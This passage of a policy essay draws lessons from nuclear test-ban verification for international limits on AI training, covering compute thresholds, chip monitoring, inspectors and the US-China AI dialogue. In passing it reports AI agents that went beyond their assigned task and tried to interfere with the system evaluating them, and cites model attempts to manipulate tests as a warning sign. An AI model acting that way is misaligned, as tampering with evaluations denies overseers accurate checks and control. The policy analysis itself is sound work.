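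Outsiders also have trouble telling how much compute was used to train a model. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared, because public data was lacking. An agreement that limited training compute would therefore probably need measurements from inside the data centres.

Two invented rates illustrate how quickly a fixed limit could lose its force. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the draft's limit. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, a developer could train such a model within the limit after two years. If they cut it threefold each year, a developer could do so after a little over four years.

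The draft would restrict research to slow such improvements, and it would let governments change the limits. Even if a fixed limit became obsolete, it could still be useful to monitor chips as long as the most advanced development needed thousands of them.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The British government wants an international agreement on AI safety before it introduces a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four aims:

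- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim comes closest to verification, but it concerns experts checking companies rather than governments checking one another. The announcement did not propose a limit on training or say who would appoint the experts. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to join.

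The American government has arranged outside checks on AI companies, but they are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says the controls should ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

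An auditor hired by a company is unlikely to reassure a rival government. Still, companies and auditors might learn through such audits how to examine models without exposing secrets, and Scher and Thiergart point out that many verification methods would serve both domestic and international rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested going further by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to internal models, records and communications.

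China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

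Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements would not restrain either country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and reduce the danger of accidental escalation.

The next exchange was due in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an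 alert.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears ready to limit its own developers by treaty. Leicht said in September that Trump had shown no interest in slowing development. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind, however, if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

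The two sides would also need institutions that could carry out an agreement. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several linked arrangements, such as technical exchanges between expert bodies under political supervision, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

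## Which test-ban lessons carry over to AI

Several researchers have compared nuclear arms control with possible agreements on AI. They generally find the nuclear record useful but disagree on how encouraging it is.

### What the comparisons conclude

Baker, who later helped design the six layers of AI monitoring, studied three kinds of treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023): treaties to stop more countries getting the bomb, treaties to limit American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors did fail. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, at first concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In Iraq, the weapons programme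 operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

Baker's conclusion is "qualified optimism". If researchers find affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and governments set up a limited monitoring system that they can easily extend, the main foreseeable obstacles to checking large training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. The track record behind this is weaker than it sounds, because few governments are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems, and Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about a well-kept secret.

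Daley (2026) is more worried. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay that considers a rule on declaring large training runs, he first warns that evidence of compliance and valuable secrets come from the same place. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Missile silos are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large data centres somewhere between silos and fermenters.

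Daley's second warning is that better monitoring can also mean better spying. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. His third is that governments decide politically how much verification is adequate. His main argument is that these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

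A recent case shows part of this conflict inside one country. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival government reading the assessment would have to take much of it on trust.

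Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies lead its development and that software is hard to observe. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two fields differ greatly, because it provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear method would not work for AI is useful too. But there is only one nuclear history to learn from, and Hatz adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can finish their research.

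### Judge the whole secret project

The cavity theory was most convincing when people considered only the muffled signal. It became less convincing after official studies of whether a country could carry out the entire test in secret. A hidden training run would also need several things at once, including chips that monitors had not counted, a site, a power supply and skilled staff who kept quiet.

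In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety use similar reasoning to argue that a slowdown need not wait for cheat-proof technology. Sceptics argue that a determined government could defeat the devices that report what chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja reply that monitors would not have to depend on these devices. They propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where the inspectors could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Anyone cheating would then have to deceive the inspectors as well as the devices.

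But inspectors can be present only at companies they know about, and Iraq hid its programme from inspectors who were next door. To find secret projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They are confident these would reveal how many chips exist. Scher and Thiergart are less sure, at least about chips sold before an agreement.

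The main weakness in applying this lesson to AI is the lack of evidence. Experts on hidden nuclear tests could cite radioactive leaks from Soviet sites and failed predictions at Azgir, but nobody has a comparable record of governments trying to conceal large training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", but it gives no measurements, and silos are a weak comparison because they are large and never move. Still, analysts should not conclude from a long list of obstacles that a secret AI project is unlikely until they have some idea of how hard each obstacle is for a capable state.

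### Test disputed claims early

Latter's theory became a major objection to a test ban in 1959, but the West first tested it with a nuclear explosion in a cavity more than three years after the limited ban. Governments could test disputed claims about AI monitoring much sooner, because trying to defeat a monitoring device in a laboratory doesn't violate a treaty or spread fallout.

Some of this work has begun. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing monitoring methods on racks of AI chips. A government-funded red team has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo and Lucid both develop verification technology and could profit if governments adopt it, so it matters that someone else controls the tests.

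Rivals might also test equipment together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite it as an example of cooperation that helped arms control. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

The 1988 experiment is limited evidence that joint tests can bring about an agreement, because the threshold treaty already existed and both governments wanted to make it work. The Group of Scientific Experts is a better precedent. Daley writes that the group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty.

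Joint tests could also teach a rival how to cheat, which is partly why the American government kept Latter's paper secret for months. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of cooperation on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. To reduce this danger, Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance which threats to test, disclose who is paying and have independent teams repeat the work. A vetted panel could handle the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions and margins of error without describing the methods.

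Such a panel could have helped in 1959, when supporters of a ban could not publicly answer an objection that was still secret. But each government would have to trust the panel with its secrets and believe its findings.

### Decide how much detection is enough

In 1958 an American official asked how airtight a control system had to be, and his colleagues never settled on an answer. Daley similarly argues that both numbers in the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections were political judgements. He is largely right, although American officials started from estimates of how many earthquakes would remain unexplained.

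Governments that wanted to limit AI training would have to decide the smallest secret training run that monitors must catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how soon. They would also need a rule for counting runs split among several sites. Engineers' estimates of what a monitoring system would achieve cannot settle how much risk a government should accept.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a standard based on deterrence. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible and would aim to make cheating so easy to detect, and so damaging to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. Baker describes cheating as not very attractive under the 2002 treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, which had no formal verification methods of its own. American intelligence agencies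 doubted they could verify the treaty once an earlier treaty's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would be expensive to maintain.

Judging what a cheat would gain is harder in AI than in nuclear testing. Weapon designers could explain roughly what a country might learn from a 1 kt test, but no one can use a model's training compute to predict its abilities as reliably.

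AI companies are discussing other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but finds drawbacks in using it as a limit. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have quite different abilities.

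Until governments can better estimate what a violation would be worth, they will have to choose a standard under much greater uncertainty than the test-ban negotiators faced. They can at least say openly which part of the choice comes from measurements and which from their fears about losing the race.

### Leave room for revision

For three years, diplomats treated the 1958 design of 170 to 180 control posts as fixed, while scientists kept revising the estimates behind it. Compute limits may need revising even more often. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these lower-compute models advanced the state of the art.

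McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. American analysts had similarly overestimated Soviet explosions when they lacked data from the test sites.

Anthropic earlier supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish warned that the higher threshold could miss capable models, and said that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. According to Wagman, AI agents in that incident went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

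How quickly governments can correct a rule depends partly on where they put it. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Broader inspection rights needed approval from national legislatures, so they took years longer and, Baker finds, still apply in fewer countries. Negotiators of an AI treaty could write broad inspection rights into the text from the start and let a technical body adjust the compute thresholds.

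Flexibility has risks, however. Some negotiators who designed the IAEA's safeguards feared that governments would use flexibility to weaken them. New findings can also damage trust. When the United States announced its findings in January 1959, Soviet delegates took them for an excuse to demand more inspectors. Regular reviews would make a revision look less like a manoeuvre. Reviewers should also hold evidence to the same standard whether it makes monitoring look better or worse.

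As detection improved, the American plan of 1960 would have lowered the threshold above which explosions were banned. Pachocki's proposal also ties limits to monitoring, but progress would loosen them rather than tighten them. Companies would hold back at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go further.

### Agree how to handle suspicious events

The Geneva experts never settled who could order an inspection. More than six years after the suspicious event near Lop Nur, no inspectors had investigated it. AI monitors will also find things they cannot immediately explain, such as missing records or a mismatch between a data centre's power use and its declared work.

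Wagman suggests that governments agree beforehand on warning signs and on what each side must do if those signs appear. The signs could include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. Certain kinds of development would then slow or pause before a dangerous ability appeared. Anthropic likewise argues that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Governments may find such rules easier to accept before they know whose project will cause concern first.

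Some questions about compliance can stay open without causing a crisis. At the end of its review for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest safeguards. It did not accuse all 60 of cheating or give up on the system.

AI monitors may not have time for such patience, because a training run can finish within months. Daley therefore recommends a fast procedure for challenging the other side, with consequences that escalate from closer inspection to loss of market access. But a fast procedure could punish innocent countries. In 1997, the CIA took about three months to withdraw a false alarm about a Russian test. It would be safer to start with demands that an innocent country can easily meet, such as preserving records and admitting inspectors, and to impose penalties only if the country refuses or stronger evidence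 emerges.

### Compare the agreement with having none

In 1963 Robert McNamara compared the risks of a test ban with the risks of having none, while the Joint Chiefs focused on what the Soviet Union could hide under a ban. Governments have often accepted agreements they cannot check. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, but called this a fragile choice because nothing slows the collapse of such agreements when trust declines.

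The value of a partial agreement depends on what it still allows. The limited ban of 1963 sharply reduced fallout, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground. Similarly, if an AI agreement restricted only the public release of models, companies and governments could keep building more powerful models and using them internally. Even a limit on large training runs would leave gaps. Daley notes that a reasoning model can gain new abilities without another training run if its developer gives it more compute when it answers questions.

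A modest deal might still be worthwhile. A rule on declaring large training runs, like the one Daley examines, would give the United States and China some warning of each other's progress. The rule would do less to slow an AI race than the limited ban did to reduce fallout, but it would give both countries practice in monitoring.

Choussat and Khoja also argue that opening laboratories to inspectors would expose less than it seems, because governments can already steal AI companies' secrets through hacking and insiders. Hatz cites a historical study by Toby Ord that offers some support. It describes how Soviet spies got round the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government might still refuse to hand a rival secrets that the rival would otherwise have to steal.

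There are two serious arguments against accepting a weak agreement. A partial success can reduce the pressure for anything better, and after 1963 the three governments waited fourteen years to reopen talks on a complete test ban. An agreement can also make matters worse. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. A weak agreement is therefore not always better than none, and comparing the two requires an estimate of who would cheat, what they would gain and how the race would continue without a treaty.

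### One violation may be enough

Some differences between the two fields could reverse these lessons. A secret weapons programme usually needed several tests, so a 30 per cent chance of catching any one test meant about a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one of three. An AI cheat might need only one forbidden training run, and the chance of catching it would then stay at 30 per cent.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. A large run lasts for weeks or months, so monitors have more than one chance to notice it. These chances are not independent, though, because monitors who miss a site in the first month will probably miss it in the third. Developers also need to experiment before a large run. Anthropic describes most AI progress as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. But many of those experiments could be small enough to be legal, so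 finding them would not prove that anyone planned a violation.

Quick detection also matters more for AI than for nuclear tests. If monitors discovered a secret nuclear test a week after it happened, other countries would usually still have time to respond before the tester could deploy a new weapon. A finished AI model is ready to copy and use. Daley writes that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning".

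AI monitors would therefore need a higher chance of catching each violation than test-ban monitors did, and they would need to catch it during the run. A yearly quota of inspections, like the one negotiators argued over in 1963, would be a poor model. Permanent inspectors or devices that continuously record what chips are doing would suit the problem better.

### A signal that keeps shrinking

Every improvement in seismic instruments made hidden nuclear tests easier to find, because a 1 kt explosion in a given rock shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1958, and earthquakes have not become more common. Between 1959 and the mid-1990s, the magnitude of the smallest event that a global network could reliably detect fell by about one unit, a tenfold gain in sensitivity.

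Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model threefold each year. Monitors would have to make the same tenfold gain in about two years just to keep up. The legitimate activity around a secret run is also growing. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022. Even if capacity only tripled each year, the secret run's share of it would shrink ninefold annually.

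Anthropic's figures made some people wonder whether compute limits were already too late. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had described most but not all of its models, and that the strongest might have used more compute. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research, but he argued that rules should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

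Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives AI monitors one advantage that seismologists lacked. Baker contrasts this with the more scattered sources of uranium and nuclear equipment. But enriching uranium in centrifuges releases distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy argued against accepting an inadequate monitoring system in the hope that it would improve. He was too cautious about the test ban, because seismic monitoring did improve. His argument is stronger for AI, because the training runs an agreement would forbid are getting smaller. A system that monitored only the largest runs could become less useful every year unless its rules also changed. But waiting would not help either, since the forbidden runs would be even smaller by the time negotiations resumed.

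### Less time for research

The Group of Scientific Experts could work for two decades because the basic problem remained much the same. Anthropic says that earlier verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that "We don't have that long". Similarly, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

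Governments applying the lesson about early testing therefore cannot expect to finish the research before they negotiate. *Verification for International AI Governance* still recommends starting now, because research can reduce the costs and security concerns that would hinder a later agreement. Daley proposes short cycles of testing and revision, beginning with national or unofficial exercises if governments are not ready to work together.

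Another option is to begin with simple methods. Choussat and Khoja would send human inspectors first and use the time gained from a slowdown to develop better equipment. The nuclear record gives this some support. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered every declared facility, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. However, the IAEA's expansion took about three decades and required a near disaster in Iraq.

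Simple methods also require political will. Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan does, and they think a crisis could create it quickly. Goldstein is more doubtful about Beijing and argues that China's interest in safeguards has largely been a way to reduce the American lead.

### When to assume the worst

Assuming the worst is reasonable when a single missed violation could cause severe and lasting harm and nobody could respond in time after discovering it. One small hidden nuclear test by a country that already had thousands of warheads did not come close to meeting those conditions. A secret AI training run might meet them if it gave one country a permanent advantage over all the others or produced a system that people could not control. But nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be permanent, so critics of an AI agreement should have to defend that assumption too.

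A critic who assumes the worst about an agreement should also consider the worst that could happen without one. If both worst cases are catastrophic, comparing them cannot show which choice is better, so governments have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Genuine doubts can be hard to distinguish from what Daley calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Four questions based on episodes from the test-ban debate may help.

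| Question | Test-ban episode | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critic judge evasion and detection by the same standard? | In 1959 the American delegation counted an untested way to hide explosions but gave no credit to untested ways to detect them | Does the critic count unproven ways to fool monitors while ignoring unproven ways to catch cheats? |
| Does the critic support research that could settle the question? | The Berkner Panel asked for experiments to check the cavity theory | Would the critic accept the results of independent tests? |
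| Does the critic say how much detection would be enough? | American officials left this open in 1958 | How large a secret training run must monitors be able to find? |
| Would a change that meets the objection win the critic's support? | Teller opposed the 1963 treaty although it left underground tests legal | Would the critic support a narrower agreement without the disputed rule? |

These questions are more useful for deciding how to respond to an objection than for judging someone's motives. Teller wanted to defeat the Geneva network, but the cavity theory he promoted was correct. People can also make unnecessary demands in good faith. Some senators insisted that New START, a 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range weapons, include an exchange of missile flight data. Baker reports that the chief American negotiator thought the treaty no longer needed the data for verification,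 but the two countries agreed to exchange them anyway.

Supporters of an agreement deserve the same scrutiny. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether AI companies that call for a slower race are also protecting their commercial interests. One sign of good faith is a company's willingness to accept rules that would put it at a disadvantage. McCandlish said that the lower compute threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That counts in the proposal's favour, although the claim of greater efficiency also makes Anthropic look good.
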